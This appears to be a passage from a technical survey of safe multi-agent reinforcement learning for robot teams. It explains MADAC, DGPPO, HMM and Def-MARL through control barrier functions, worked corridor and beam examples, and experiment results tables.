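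*Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with the same structure and shows that the result can depend on the order in which the agents update. Suppose robot 1 starts by turning and robot 2 by going straight. If robot 2 updates first, it turns as well, and the beam clears the pillar. If robot 1 updates first, it switches to going straight, and the procedure gets stuck at the collision.

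Li and Azizan acknowledge this limitation and call the resulting set the maximal identifiable controlled invariant set, since it may be smaller than the largest controlled invariant set. The agents can't distinguish states that the procedure has missed from states where a violation is inevitable, so they stop pursuing reward in both. Shield synthesis avoids this problem by considering every joint action, but doing so takes too much computation for larger teams.

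Learning by small adjustments does not automatically solve the problem. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) examines a similar game with one state and two agents. Near the worse equilibrium, a small change by one agent mainly produces mismatched actions with low reward, so that agent's gradient does not reflect the benefit of a joint change.

Adding randomness can help agents escape a poor equilibrium. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a game in which two agents earn 5 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B and 20 if both choose C. Each agent started with a 60% chance of choosing A. HAPPO and MAPPO, which optimise reward alone, settled on A and earned 5. The paper's own algorithm, HASAC, adds a bonus for random action choices, and it found the equilibrium worth 20. MADAC builds on HASAC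 and uses this bonus for its task policies. Its safety policies are deterministic and don't receive the bonus, so they have no comparable help in escaping an equilibrium like the one with the beam.

### The deep-learning version

MADAC gives each agent one neural network for its task policy and another for its safety policy. During training, the team also has two networks that estimate future reward and two that estimate the safety value Qₕ(x, u) of a joint action. MADAC uses the more pessimistic estimate from each pair to avoid overestimating reward or safety. The agents act with their task policies, store their experience, and repeatedly learn from samples of it.

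For each sampled state, MADAC checks whether the estimated safety value under the safety policies is at most 0. If it isn't, the task policy learns to imitate the safety policy by reducing the squared difference between their actions. If it is, the task policy learns to seek reward within the safety constraint. Here MADAC has to depart from the exact procedure, because a robot's motor commands are continuous and no program can list all the permitted ones. Each agent therefore has a Lagrange multiplier λᵢ and maximises

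$$Q(x,u)-\lambda_i\,Q_h(x,u)$$

plus the bonus for randomness, where Q is the estimated future reward. The agents still update in random order, and each one takes the earlier agents' new policies into account. The multiplier rises or falls in proportion to the average of Qₕ over the sampled states that passed the safety check.

This brings back part of the problem with zero budgets. With the definition of V above, an exact safety value is never negative, so an exact Qₕ could raise λᵢ but never lower it. In practice, λᵢ can fall when estimation errors make the average negative. One advantage of this definition over a budget is that safe states can't offset unsafe ones in the average. The variant with the (1 − γₕ)h(x) term gives safe states negative values, which lets λᵢ fall but also lets safe states offset unsafe ones.

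The safety check is also sensitive to small errors in the network's output. If the network outputs 0.01 for a permanently safe state, the task policy copies the safety policy there and may give up reward. If it outputs −0.01 for a state where a violation has become inevitable, the task policy seeks reward there.

In the revised version of their paper, Li and Azizan state that the strict convergence guarantees do not in general carry over to MADAC. They argue that the theory is still useful because it determines the training objectives and shows how to separate safety from reward. Improvised objectives, they say, often make training unstable. After training, nothing checks the joint action before the agents carry it out.

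The same group has since shown how to guarantee safety for a single agent. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) write that policies trained under constraints of this kind generally have no formal proof of safety. Their method also learns a safety policy, but uses it only to return the system to a small region where a simple controller provably keeps it safe. At every step, the method simulates the safety policy from the current state and restricts the task policy to actions that preserve a path back to this region. The safety policy needs no separate proof because the method checks in simulation whether it reaches the region.

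This achieved 100% safety in a lane-keeping task and in a looping manoeuvre by a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It requires known, deterministic dynamics and a certified region. A team would also need to simulate all agents together and enforce a restriction on their joint action while they act, which MADAC avoids.

### Results on three simulated robots

Li and Azizan tested MADAC in MuJoCo on three robots, each divided among agents in two ways. The reward is mainly for forward speed, with small deductions for energy use.

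| Robot | Agents x joints per agent | Speed limit | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2x3, 3x2 | 2.5 | torso angle between −0.3 and 0.3 |
| Walker2D | 2x3, 3x2 | 1.5 | torso height between 1.0 and 1.8 |
| Ant | 2x4, 4x2 | none | torso height between 0.2 and 1.0, no flipping over, no contact with zigzag walls |

The paper compares MADAC with two unconstrained algorithms, HAPPO and HASAC, and two constrained ones, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Each algorithm ran with five random seeds per configuration. The paper reports the results as training curves of reward and violations per episode, with no table of final values.

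HAPPO and HASAC violated the constraints heavily in all six configurations. MADAC earned much more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO-Lagrangian was as safe as MADAC on HalfCheetah but had more violations on Walker2D and Ant. MACPO did worst of the three constrained algorithms and had trouble reaching zero violations even on HalfCheetah, the simplest robot.

On Ant, MADAC earned about as much reward as HASAC, with far fewer violations. This is probably easier on Ant than on the other robots because Ant has no speed limit. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, the unconstrained algorithms earn part of their reward by exceeding the speed limit, which a safe policy cannot do. The reward gap between MADAC and HASAC on those robots is therefore partly due to the speed limit rather than to MADAC itself.

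MADAC is not safe during training. On HalfCheetah, MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly learned to run fast and violated the speed limit heavily before they learned to slow down. MACPO had fewer violations in this early phase, which Li and Azizan attribute to the other two algorithms being better at seeking reward. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) supports this explanation with similar speed-limited tasks. After a million steps, neither of its two baselines, one of which was MACPO, had learned to move fast, so their close-to-zero costs do not show that they had learned to obey the limit.

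MACPO's curves on Ant are not directly comparable with the others. Episodes normally continued after a violation, but MACPO failed to learn on Ant under that rule, so its episodes there ended at a violation. An episode that ends early collects no further reward or violations.

Li and Azizan took the settings for MAPPO-Lagrangian from its official code, which barely changes the multiplier. They raised the multiplier's learning rate on Walker2D for both MAPPO-Lagrangian and MADAC, but otherwise used the same settings for every robot. MAPPO-Lagrangian may therefore have run with an effectively fixed penalty on HalfCheetah and Ant.

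MADAC also has a stronger underlying learning algorithm. Like HASAC, it reuses stored experience, while MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian need fresh data for every update. On Ant, HASAC got substantially more reward than HAPPO when neither had a safety mechanism, so some of MADAC's lead over the constrained algorithms probably comes from HASAC rather than from having two policies. Testing HASAC with one policy per agent and an ordinary Lagrange multiplier would separate the two effects, but the experiments don't include this.

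## Learned barrier functions for agents that see only their neighbours: DGPPO

Li and Azizan's convergence proof requires every agent to see the full state. In a large team, a robot usually observes only the robots and obstacles within sensor range, and its neighbours change as it moves. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces DGPPO for this setting. DGPPO trains the agents' policy together with a control barrier function that takes only an agent's own observation as input. Unlike older methods based on barrier functions, it needs neither a model of the dynamics nor a policy that can already do the task.

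### How fast a team may approach the boundary

A control barrier function B assigns a number to each state, and the team should stay in the states where B(x) ≤ 0. None of these states may be unsafe, and from each of them some joint action must lead to a next state x′ with

$$B(x')-B(x)+\alpha B(x)\le 0,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad B(x')\le(1-\alpha)\,B(x).$$

Suppose B = −1 at the start. With α = 0.3, the value may rise to at most −0.7 after one step, −0.49 after two and −0.343 after three. The team can use up to 30% of its remaining margin at each step, so B never crosses zero. With α = 0, B may not rise at all, so the team can never move closer to the boundary. With α = 1.2, the next value may be as high as +0.2, which is outside the set, so α must be below 1. The general definition allows a function in place of α, with a matching restriction.

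For the corridor robots, a suitable function is B = (v₁² + v₂²)/2 − g, which is the negative of the gap that would remain if both robots braked fully. At 2 m/s, B stays the same if both brake, and each robot that holds its speed for a second adds 2. At a gap of 10 m, B is −6, so with α = 0.3, B can be at most −4.2 at the next step. If one robot held its speed, B would be −4, so both have to brake, even though they need only a combined 4 m to stop. One robot may hold its speed if the gap is at least about 10.7 m, and both may if it is at least about 17.3 m. With α = 0, both would have to brake even at a gap of 100 m. For a fixed barrier function, a smaller α makes the robots slow down earlier and earn less reward.

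### Filtering the actions of an existing policy

The older way to use a barrier function is a safety filter. It takes the action u_nom that an existing policy proposes and finds the closest action that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad B(f(x,u))-B(x)+\alpha B(x)\le 0.$$

This is a post-shield for continuous actions. When it is combined with learning, the agent samples an action and a quadratic program turns it into a safe one (*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, 2025).

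The filter needs the dynamics f to predict the next state. In continuous time, the calculation is fast if the action enters the dynamics linearly, because the barrier condition is then linear in the action. In discrete time, B(f(x, u)) can be nonlinear in u even for simple systems, and the optimisation may be too hard to solve at every step.

It also needs a valid barrier function, which is difficult to write by hand when motors have limited force. The constraint function h = −g, for instance, doesn't work in the corridor. With α = 0.3, it lets both robots hold their speed when the gap is 13.5 m, because the next gap, 9.5 m, is more than 70% of 13.5 m. The condition then requires a gap of at least 6.65 m one second later, but full braking leaves only 6.5 m, so the filter has no solution.

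*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) learns the barrier function instead. An agent's margin also depends on how its neighbours move, so the exact filter must choose all agents' actions together. GCBF+ solves this joint problem only during training and trains a neural network to imitate the solutions from local observations. It still requires known dynamics and an existing controller that steers each agent towards its goal.

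That controller limits how well the team can do. A filter minimises the change to the current action without accounting for later effects. If a controller steers straight at a goal behind a wide obstacle, the closest safe action may be to stop at the obstacle and stay there. In tests with up to 1,024 agents in a fixed area, GCBF+ was safer than the other methods at high densities, but a smaller share of agents reached their goals as the area became more crowded. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deadlocks that the goal-seeking controller could not resolve. InforMARL, an unconstrained multi-agent learner with a collision penalty, brought nearly all agents to their goals but had much lower safety rates.

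### Why the constraint-value function of any policy works

DGPPO gets its barrier function by evaluating the current policy. The constraint-value function V(x), the worst value of h still to come under a deterministic joint policy, equals max{h(x), V(x′)}. It follows that V(x′) ≤ V(x), since a maximum is at least as large as each of its terms. If V(x) ≤ 0, then −αV(x) is at least 0, and therefore

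$$V(x')-V(x)\;\le\;0\;\le\;-\alpha V(x).$$

That is the barrier condition, and the policy's own action satisfies it. When the corridor robots start 5 m apart and both brake, V is −1 at every step, so the left-hand side of the condition is −1 + 1 − 0.3 = −0.3. If one robot holds its speed for the first second, V rises to 1 and the left-hand side becomes 1 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.7, which breaks the condition.

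The proof holds for any deterministic policy, including a bad one. If the robots never brake, V is positive whenever they are approaching each other, so V is a valid barrier function that certifies none of these states. Training then has to enlarge the certified set. DGPPO applies the same inequality where V is positive, which requires V to shrink there, for example from 1 to at most 0.7 in the next step. A policy that leads to a collision violates this requirement, because V stays at 1 until the worst moment has passed. The algorithm responds to the violation by changing the policy in that state.

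### Learning from violations without a model

For a transition from x to x′, let C = V(x′) − V(x) + αV(x), so the transition satisfies the barrier condition when C ≤ 0. Requiring C to be at most 0 only on average would let good transitions offset bad ones. For example, if nine transitions have C = −0.5 and a tenth has C = 2, the average is −0.25, even though the tenth may take the team out of the safe set.

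DGPPO therefore averages max{0, C}, which is 0.2 in this example. This average is zero only if C ≤ 0 with probability one over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there. The same method turns a state-wise constraint into a zero budget. A Lagrange multiplier on this average could only grow, so DGPPO instead uses a weight ν with a fixed schedule. The weight starts at 1 and doubles twice, after half and after three quarters of the training updates.

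An earlier single-agent method, CRPO, also avoids multipliers. It improves reward while the constraint holds and reduces the violation while it does not. Applied directly here, that rule would discard the reward information from an entire batch of experience because of one bad transition. DGPPO makes the choice separately for each transition. With signs converted from cost to reward, agent i learns from

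$$\tilde A_i=\begin{cases}A_i & \text{if } C_i\le 0,\\ -\nu\,C_i & \text{if } C_i>0,\end{cases}$$

where Aᵢ is the usual reward advantage, and Cᵢ is the largest value among the agent's constraints. The policy makes actions with a high Ãᵢ more likely, with the clipping rule of PPO to limit each change. An action that breaks the barrier condition thus becomes less likely, however much reward it brings.

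This separation would be exact if the policy had its own parameters for every state, because reward updates in one state then couldn't undo safety updates in another. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so Zhang and colleagues can't guarantee the separation and justify the rule by its results.

DGPPO needs two kinds of runs. In one, the agents sample actions from their policy, which lets DGPPO compare different actions and estimate how to change the policy without knowing f. In the other, each agent always takes its most likely action, and DGPPO learns V from these runs. Learning V from the random runs would invalidate the proof, because safe runs could offset collisions in the average, as they did for the corridor robots that braked at random. In the experiments, it also lowered both safety and reward.

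### Neighbours that come and go

For each agent to use its own barrier function, V has to depend only on what that agent observes. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does, but this fails if the sensing range is too short. Suppose the corridor robots can see only 3.5 m ahead. At 2 m/s, a robot 3.6 m from another and a robot in an empty corridor observe the same thing, but the first can no longer avoid a collision, so no function of the observation can give the correct value of V for both.

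Even with enough range, the observation changes abruptly when another agent comes into view, and the estimated margin could jump with it. DGPPO uses a graph neural network in which agents and obstacles are nodes, and edges connect each agent to whatever it senses. The network combines the neighbours in a weighted sum:

$$B(o_i)=\xi_1\Big(\sum_{j\in N_i}w(o_{ij})\,\xi_2(o_{ij}),\;\xi_3(o_i^y)\Big).$$

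Nᵢ is the set of neighbours, oᵢⱼ is what agent i observes about agent j, and oᵢʸ is what it observes about goals and obstacles. The functions ξ₁, ξ₂ and ξ₃ are learned, and w is an attention weight that determines how much each neighbour counts. If w is zero near the edge of the sensing range, an agent can enter or leave the range without changing B.

The proof makes "near" precise. If an agent can travel at most d̄ in one step, the distance between two agents can change by at most 2d̄, so the weight must be zero beyond R − 2d̄, where R is the sensing radius. For R = 0.5 and d̄ = 0.03, this threshold is 0.44. Training does not force the weights to zero there. Zhang and colleagues plotted the learned weights in GCBF+, which uses the same kind of network, and found that they approached zero near the sensing radius even though training did not require it.

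A local barrier function also transfers to larger teams. If it satisfies the condition for the largest number of agents that can fit safely within a radius of 2R + 2d̄, it does so for any larger team. The theorem assumes that each agent's motion depends only on its own state and action, so it doesn't cover robots that push the same box.

To test this transfer, Zhang and colleagues trained DGPPO with 8 agents and then ran it with up to 512 at the same density. The safety rate, the share of agents that stay safe for a whole run, was 100% with 8 agents and 98.5% with 512, so nearly eight of the 512 agents violated a constraint in an average run. They state that DGPPO cannot handle densities much higher than those used in training.

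### Results in seven environments

The main experiments used three agents in seven environments. In four environments, agents with simulated LiDAR (laser distance sensors) had to reach assigned goals, cover a set of goals, form a line, or reach goals while steering like a bicycle. In two others, the agents pushed a package from the inside, and in the last they rotated a heavy bar. Zhang and colleagues ran each algorithm with three random seeds and tested each trained policy from 32 starting conditions.

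The baselines were InforMARL with several fixed penalties for violations, InforMARL with a penalty that increased during training, and MAPPO-Lagrangian with two starting multipliers and with a higher multiplier learning rate. In every environment, DGPPO earned the most reward among the methods with a safety rate near 100%. It roughly matched the reward of baselines that ignored safety. The paper plots these results without giving an exact figure for the reward DGPPO gave up.

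DGPPO used the same settings on every task, whereas the best penalty varied between tasks. This is a practical advantage because a designer rarely knows the right penalty in advance. However, a penalty tuned for one task might not do much worse than DGPPO on that task. The comparison with the MAPPO-Lagrangian variants is weaker evidence because Lagrange multipliers are problematic when the threshold is zero.

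On the line-forming task, DGPPO performed about as well with five and seven agents as with three, while the baselines became less consistent. It also did best on two running tasks from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Neither set of experiments compared DGPPO with MACPO.

DGPPO collects twice as much experience per update as the baselines because it uses two kinds of runs. To check whether this explained its lead, Zhang and colleagues gave the three best baselines in the bar-rotating task twice as much data. Some improved and others got worse, but none matched DGPPO.

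The experiments that removed or changed parts of DGPPO show which parts matter:

| Change | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | covering goals | overcautious, low reward |
| α = 1.2 | covering goals | unsafe |
| ν fixed at 1 | covering goals | lower safety rate |
| ν fixed at 4 or 8 | covering goals | reward improves more slowly |
| h as a hand-made barrier function | pushing a package | safety rate about 15% lower |
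| no barrier function, only a penalty on h > 0 | pushing a package | safety rate lower still |
| one choice between reward and safety per batch | pushing a package | safe, but much lower reward |
| the same, with average C instead of max{0, C} | pushing a package | unsafe |

Values of α between 0 and 1 made no significant difference to safety or reward, which is surprising given the corridor example. This is probably because DGPPO relearns its barrier function V as the policy changes. A small α limits how much of the margin a new action may use up, but after DGPPO relearns V, the next change can use up more. With α = 0, no change may reduce the margin, so the policy stays cautious.

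Zhang and colleagues also compared DGPPO with GCBF+ in a task where a large obstacle blocked the way to the goal. The agent trained with GCBF+ got stuck behind the obstacle, while the agent trained with DGPPO, which optimises reward over the whole run, went around it.

The DGPPO paper lists three limitations. Using two kinds of runs makes the method less sample-efficient, it doesn't consider random dynamics, and its safety guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, which is hard to achieve with learned networks. DGPPO also has no filter after training, so nothing corrects the policy's mistakes before the agent acts on them.

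### Carrying a payload with real drones

DGPPO had much lower safety rates in a harder application. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, So and colleagues (2026) used it to train teams of drones that carry a load on cables. They trained on a two-dimensional model with three to five drones, with the cables modelled as springs, and transferred the policy to small quadrotors without further training.

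With five simulated drones, the safety rate was 76.2%. It fell to 71.4% when LiDAR errors had a standard deviation of 3 cm and to 52.6% at 4.5 cm. Losing 5% of the messages between drones reduced it to 61.4%. Both collisions and straying too far from a drone's attachment point count as violations.

A fixed penalty did about as well as DGPPO on average reward and safety, but DGPPO brought the load within 10 cm of the goal in 84% of cases, compared with 59% for the penalty. Teams of three real drones completed all ten test scenarios. A team of six, larger than any in training, stopped half a metre short of the goal in one scenario.

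DGPPO's theory covers only the moments at which agents choose actions, but a drone can also crash between them. Choi and colleagues address this by tightening the constraints. Suppose each drone stays within ε of its planned position, and h changes by at most L per metre of error. If the policy keeps h + Lε ≤ 0 at the planned positions, the true h is at most 0. With L = 1 and ε = 5 cm, this adds a safety margin of 5 cm.

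The proof assumes that the rest of an agent's observation stays constant between decisions, although other drones and obstacles can move during that tenth of a second. A full guarantee would need an extra margin for their motion and a bound on the largest tracking error. The hardware tests instead report mean errors, mostly 3 to 5 cm.

### A learned planner above a fixed safety controller

A designer can fix the safety mechanism instead of learning a barrier function, so that agents learn only how to coordinate. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called HMM. Every eight time steps, a learned policy gives each agent a nearby position to aim for. A simple controller computes an action to move the agent towards that position, and a second controller with no learned parts makes the action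 safe.

The safety controller adds a variable μ ≥ 0 to each constraint and keeps

$$h(x)+\mu=0.$$

As long as this equation holds, h(x) = −μ ≤ 0. The pairs (x, μ) that satisfy it form a surface called the constraint manifold, and the controller allows motion only along this surface. The first part of the controller's output cancels changes in h that the agent doesn't control, such as those caused by an approaching neighbour. The second corrects small deviations from the surface, and the third is the part of the proposed action that runs along the surface. Near the boundary, μ can change only slowly, which limits how fast the agent can use up its remaining margin.

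This controller uses a direct matrix formula, while a quadratic-program filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Training with the controller took about 9.4 hours, compared with an estimated 136.8 hours with the filter. The fixed controller also makes learning easier, because it always responds to the planner's outputs in the same way.

For two agents at distance D, the constraint is

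$$h=(r+\delta)^2-D^2\le 0,\qquad \delta=d_0+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where r is the collision distance, d₀ is a fixed margin, v is the speed at which the agents approach each other, and a is their combined braking capacity. Without the fixed margin, the formula gives the corridor robots 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m, exactly the distance they need. But if one robot is already at rest, it gives only 1 m, while the moving robot needs 2 m to stop. The robot at rest would then have to back away, which drones can do but the corridor robots cannot.

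Guo and colleagues prove that agents that start on their surfaces stay safe forever, both during and after training. The proof assumes continuous time, known dynamics that are linear in the action, and feasible safe actions. Each agent must also observe its neighbours' positions and velocities and have no more active constraints than control inputs. An agent moving in a plane can therefore have at most two constraints at the boundary at once.

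These assumptions don't fully cover agents that control their acceleration. The safety margin depends on the approach speed, so an agent can cancel a neighbour's effect exactly only if it knows the neighbour's current acceleration, which it can't determine from positions and velocities. If both agents compute their accelerations at the same time, each needs the other's result first.

In practice, violations were rare. The table compares the goal-seeking controller alone, the same controller with the safety controller, and the full method. An agent succeeds if it reaches its goal and stays safe throughout.

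| Task | Safety rate: goal-seeking / with safety controller / HMM | Success rate: goal-seeking / with safety controller / HMM |
|---|---|---|
| Cover goals | 32.2% / 97.6% / 99.8% | 32.2% / 49.2% / 87.3% |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4% / 98.8% / 99.7% | 59.9% / 71.0% / 71.9% |
| Form a line | 33.3% / 96.9% / 99.7% | 33.1% / 48.2% / 85.8% |
| Steer like a bicycle | 61.0% / 97.2% / 98.6% | 59.2% / 54.7% / 64.7% |
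| Simplified drones | 74.4% / 99.6% / 99.8% | 40.0% / 42.9% / 93.7% |
| Realistic drones | 74.2% / 98.6% / 99.9% | 74.2% / 94.9% / 99.2% |

The safety controller prevents most violations by itself but often leaves agents stuck. The learned planner recovers much of the lost performance when agents have to divide goals among themselves. When each agent has an assigned goal, the planner adds only one percentage point, and more than a quarter of the agents still fail. It adds ten points when agents with assigned goals steer like bicycles.

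Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to discrete time steps, inexact observations, too many active constraints, and each agent considering only its three nearest neighbours and obstacles. HMM had higher safety and success rates than DGPPO in all six environments. When trained with three agents and tested with up to 21 agents or obstacles on a map of the same size, HMM stayed almost perfectly safe, while DGPPO and the other baselines became much less safe.

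HMM has one advantage in this comparison: its designer supplies the dynamics and the braking formula, while DGPPO has to learn from experience. However, HMM is poorly suited to tasks with physical contact, such as pushing a package or carrying a load. DGPPO can learn these tasks, but it has no controller that enforces safety while the agents act.

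## Minimising cost under a hard limit: the epigraph form and drone experiments

DGPPO needs a weight ν that sets how strongly a violation counts against reward. Def-MARL, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, uses a limit on the cost of the task instead. The agents learn a policy for every value of this limit. During a run, they use the smallest value at which they expect to stay safe. The method is based on the epigraph form, a standard way to rewrite a constrained optimisation problem. (The epigraph of a function is the set of points on or above its graph.)

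### From one constrained problem to two simpler ones

Def-MARL minimises cost instead of maximising reward, so each step has a task cost l(x, u) = −r(x, u). Let J(π) be the total cost of a run under the joint policy π, and let V(π) be its constraint-value, the worst value of h that will occur. The goal is to minimise J(π) subject to V(π) ≤ 0.

The epigraph form adds a number z as an upper bound on the cost and minimises that bound:

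$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\pi)\le 0,\quad J(\pi)-z\le 0.$$

Two numbers are both at most zero exactly when the larger one is, so the two constraints combine into one. For a given z, some policy satisfies it exactly when the policy with the smallest maximum does. This gives

$$\min_z\; z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\,\max\{V(\pi),\,J(\pi)-z\}\le 0.$$

For a given z, the inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest maximum. It has no constraints, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle it. The outer problem is to find the smallest z for which that maximum is at most zero, which is a search over a single number.

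Suppose the corridor robots are 7 m apart, and the run's cost is 6 if both brake now, 4 if one holds its speed for another second, and 2 if both hold their speed for that second. The last three columns show the maximum for different values of z.

| | Worst h | Cost | z = 2 | z = 4 | z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both brake | −3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | −3 |
| One brakes, one holds | −1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
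| Both hold | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At z = 2, the smallest maximum is 1, reached by the policy that leads to a collision. At z = 10, it is −3, reached by the most cautious policy. At z = 4, it is 0, and every smaller z makes it positive. The solution is therefore z = 4, and the safe policy with the lowest cost is the one in which one robot holds its speed.

During training, z determines whether the policy improves in safety or in cost, because only the larger term affects the maximum. When one robot holds its speed, the worst h is −1 and the cost is 4. With z = 10, the cost term is −6, so the policy is trained to increase the safety margin. With z = 2, the cost term is 2, so the policy is trained to reduce the cost. The switch occurs at z = 5, where both terms are −1.

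So and Fan (2023), in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this form for single agents. In one test, a simulated F-16 fighter jet had to settle at a low altitude without leaving a narrow flight corridor. With z fixed at 0, the jet stayed safe in 79.2% of runs and settled in 83.7%. With z = 1.8, it stayed safe in 85.6% but settled in only 2.2%. Choosing z separately for each state gave 82.3% and 84.3%, so the jet kept about half of the extra safety without losing any performance. (Some of the random starting states may have been impossible to survive.)

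*Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) applies the epigraph form outside safety, using it to encourage exploration without lowering the team's reward.

### How z changes during a run

Let W(x, z; π) be the maximum from state x onward. If the team wants to keep its total cost below z and has just incurred a cost of l(x, u), the rest of the run may cost at most z − l(x, u). Therefore

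$$W(x,z;\pi)=\max\{h(x),\;W(x',\,z-l(x,u);\,\pi)\}.$$

For example, if a run starts with z = 4 and its first three steps cost 1, 2 and 1, then z falls to 3, 1 and 0. If the first step costs 3 instead, only 1 remains for the rest of the run. The current state and z contain everything the agents need to know about the past, so z can be an extra input to their policies, and standard learning methods apply.

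Using z also avoids the ever larger policy updates that a Lagrange multiplier causes at a zero threshold. Because z is subtracted from the cost rather than multiplied by the violation, it affects which of the two gradients the policy follows, but not the size of either. If the cost term is larger, the policy follows the gradient of J(π), whether z is 1 or 100.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether multipliers would work as well as Def-MARL if they acted on the worst h instead of the sum of violations. The worst h can be negative, which would let the multiplier fall, but the multiplier kept rising in a task where agents had to reach assigned goals. The policy was unsafe with a multiplier learning rate of 0.1, while rates of 0.2 and 0.3 made training unstable and led to a much higher final cost than Def-MARL's. At least in this task, Def-MARL's advantage doesn't come only from measuring the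 worst violation.

### Training one policy for many bounds

Def-MARL trains three kinds of neural network. The policy takes an agent's observation and z, and outputs an action. A local constraint network uses the same inputs to estimate Vᵢ, the worst value of agent i's hᵢ. A central cost network estimates J, the team's future cost, from the full state and z. Each training run starts with a random z, which falls by the cost of each step. The policy learns through PPO, with max{Vᵢ, J − z} in place of the usual value function.

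Learning cost and safety separately avoids a problem that *EpiFlow* (Tayal, Tayal and Prakash, 2026) reports from training a single agent on a fixed dataset. If one network learns W directly from the recursion above, it can fit the data well while ignoring z. It then predicts only safety, because the recursion for W has the same form as the one for the constraint-value function. To prevent this, *EpiFlow* adds a training term that keeps W from falling below either the best achievable V or the best achievable cost minus z. Def-MARL computes the cost term as J − z, so its value depends directly on z whenever cost is the larger term.

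The range of z during training matters. In a task where three agents had to cover three goals, Zhang and colleagues changed the upper end of this range:

| Upper end, relative to the usual value | Safety rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 93.8% | 0.152 |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 0.155 |
| 1 | 99.0% | 0.162 |
| 1.5 | 99.0% | 0.165 |
| 2 | 99.0% | 0.228 |

If the range is too small, the agents may need a larger z than any they saw in training, and their safety estimates become unreliable. If it is too large, they get little practice near the best z and become too cautious. The designer therefore needs a rough estimate of the highest possible cost, but it can be off by 50% without doing much harm.

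### Letting each agent choose its own z

After training, the team has to solve the outer problem, but the central cost network is no longer available. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a theorem that replaces the central search with one search per agent:

$$z=\max_i z_i,\qquad z_i=\min\{z':\;V_i(o_i;\pi(\cdot,z'))\le 0\}.$$

Each agent looks for the smallest z at which it expects to stay safe, and the team then uses the largest of these values.

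The first part of the proof shows that the agents don't need to know the cost. For each z, training has already found the policy with the best combination of cost and safety, so the smallest z with a safe policy gives the lowest-cost safe policy. In the corridor, the solution to the inner problem is "both hold" for z below 3, "one holds" between 3 and 7, and "both brake" above 7. A search based on safety alone stops at 3 instead of 4, but finds the same policy.

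The second part shows that increasing z never makes the team's worst violation larger, provided that no two values of z lead to the same cost. The proof then applies this result to each agent separately, which isn't valid. Suppose two robots carry a beam between two shelves and can take three routes:

| Route | Robot 1's worst h | Robot 2's worst h | Cost | Best route when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
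| Fast | −1 | 2 | 2 | z is below 2 |
| Medium | 1 | −1 | 4 | z is between 2 and 5 |
| Slow | −1 | −1 | 6 | z is above 5 |

Robot 1 is safe on the fast route, so it chooses the lowest z available. Robot 2 chooses a z just above 2. The larger value leads to the medium route, where robot 1 hits its shelf. As z rises, the team's worst violation falls from 2 to 1 to −1, but robot 1's own violation rises at first. The same can happen with a continuous range of routes, where every z leads to a different cost, as the theorem requires.

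The theorem would hold if each agent instead looked for the smallest z above which it always stays safe. Robot 1 would then choose a value just above 5, and the team would take the slow route.

In theory, agents that can communicate, directly or through others, must agree on one z. In the main experiments, each agent used its own zᵢ, which it recomputed at every step with a fast root-finding method. Sharing the values made little difference with three agents. Across six tasks, safety rates ranged from 97.9% to 99.0% without communication and from 96.9% to 99.0% with it.

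### What a larger safety margin costs

The estimate of Vᵢ can be wrong, so Def-MARL accepts a value of z only if Vᵢ ≤ −ξ, where ξ is a margin on the estimate, not a distance. Zhang and colleagues define h so that it jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 when a constraint is broken. The true worst value of h is therefore never between −0.5 and 0.5, but a neural network's estimate can be. A larger ξ makes agents treat more of these uncertain cases as unsafe.

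They varied ξ in a task where three agents had to spread out along a line:

| Margin ξ | Safety rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 0.127 |

Raising the margin ξ from 0 to 0.5 increases the cost by about 25%, and each additional percentage point of safety adds more to the cost than the last. A percentage point adds about 0.002 between ξ = 0 and ξ = 0.2, and about 0.007 between ξ = 0.4 and ξ = 0.5. The exact increases are uncertain because they are small differences between averages, and the standard deviation of the cost is at least 0.035 in every row.

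With perfect estimates, every margin in the table would select the same policy, because no true value lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The extra cost therefore comes from errors in the learned networks, not from the safety constraint, and better estimates could reduce it.

### Simulations with up to 512 agents

The main simulations covered eight tasks. In six of them, three agents moved in a plane and had to reach goals or take up a formation without colliding. One of these also required the agents to stay within communication range of each other. The other two were running tasks from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, in which the robot had to avoid a moving wall. All the main experiments used ξ = 0.4 and three random seeds, with 32 starting conditions for each test.

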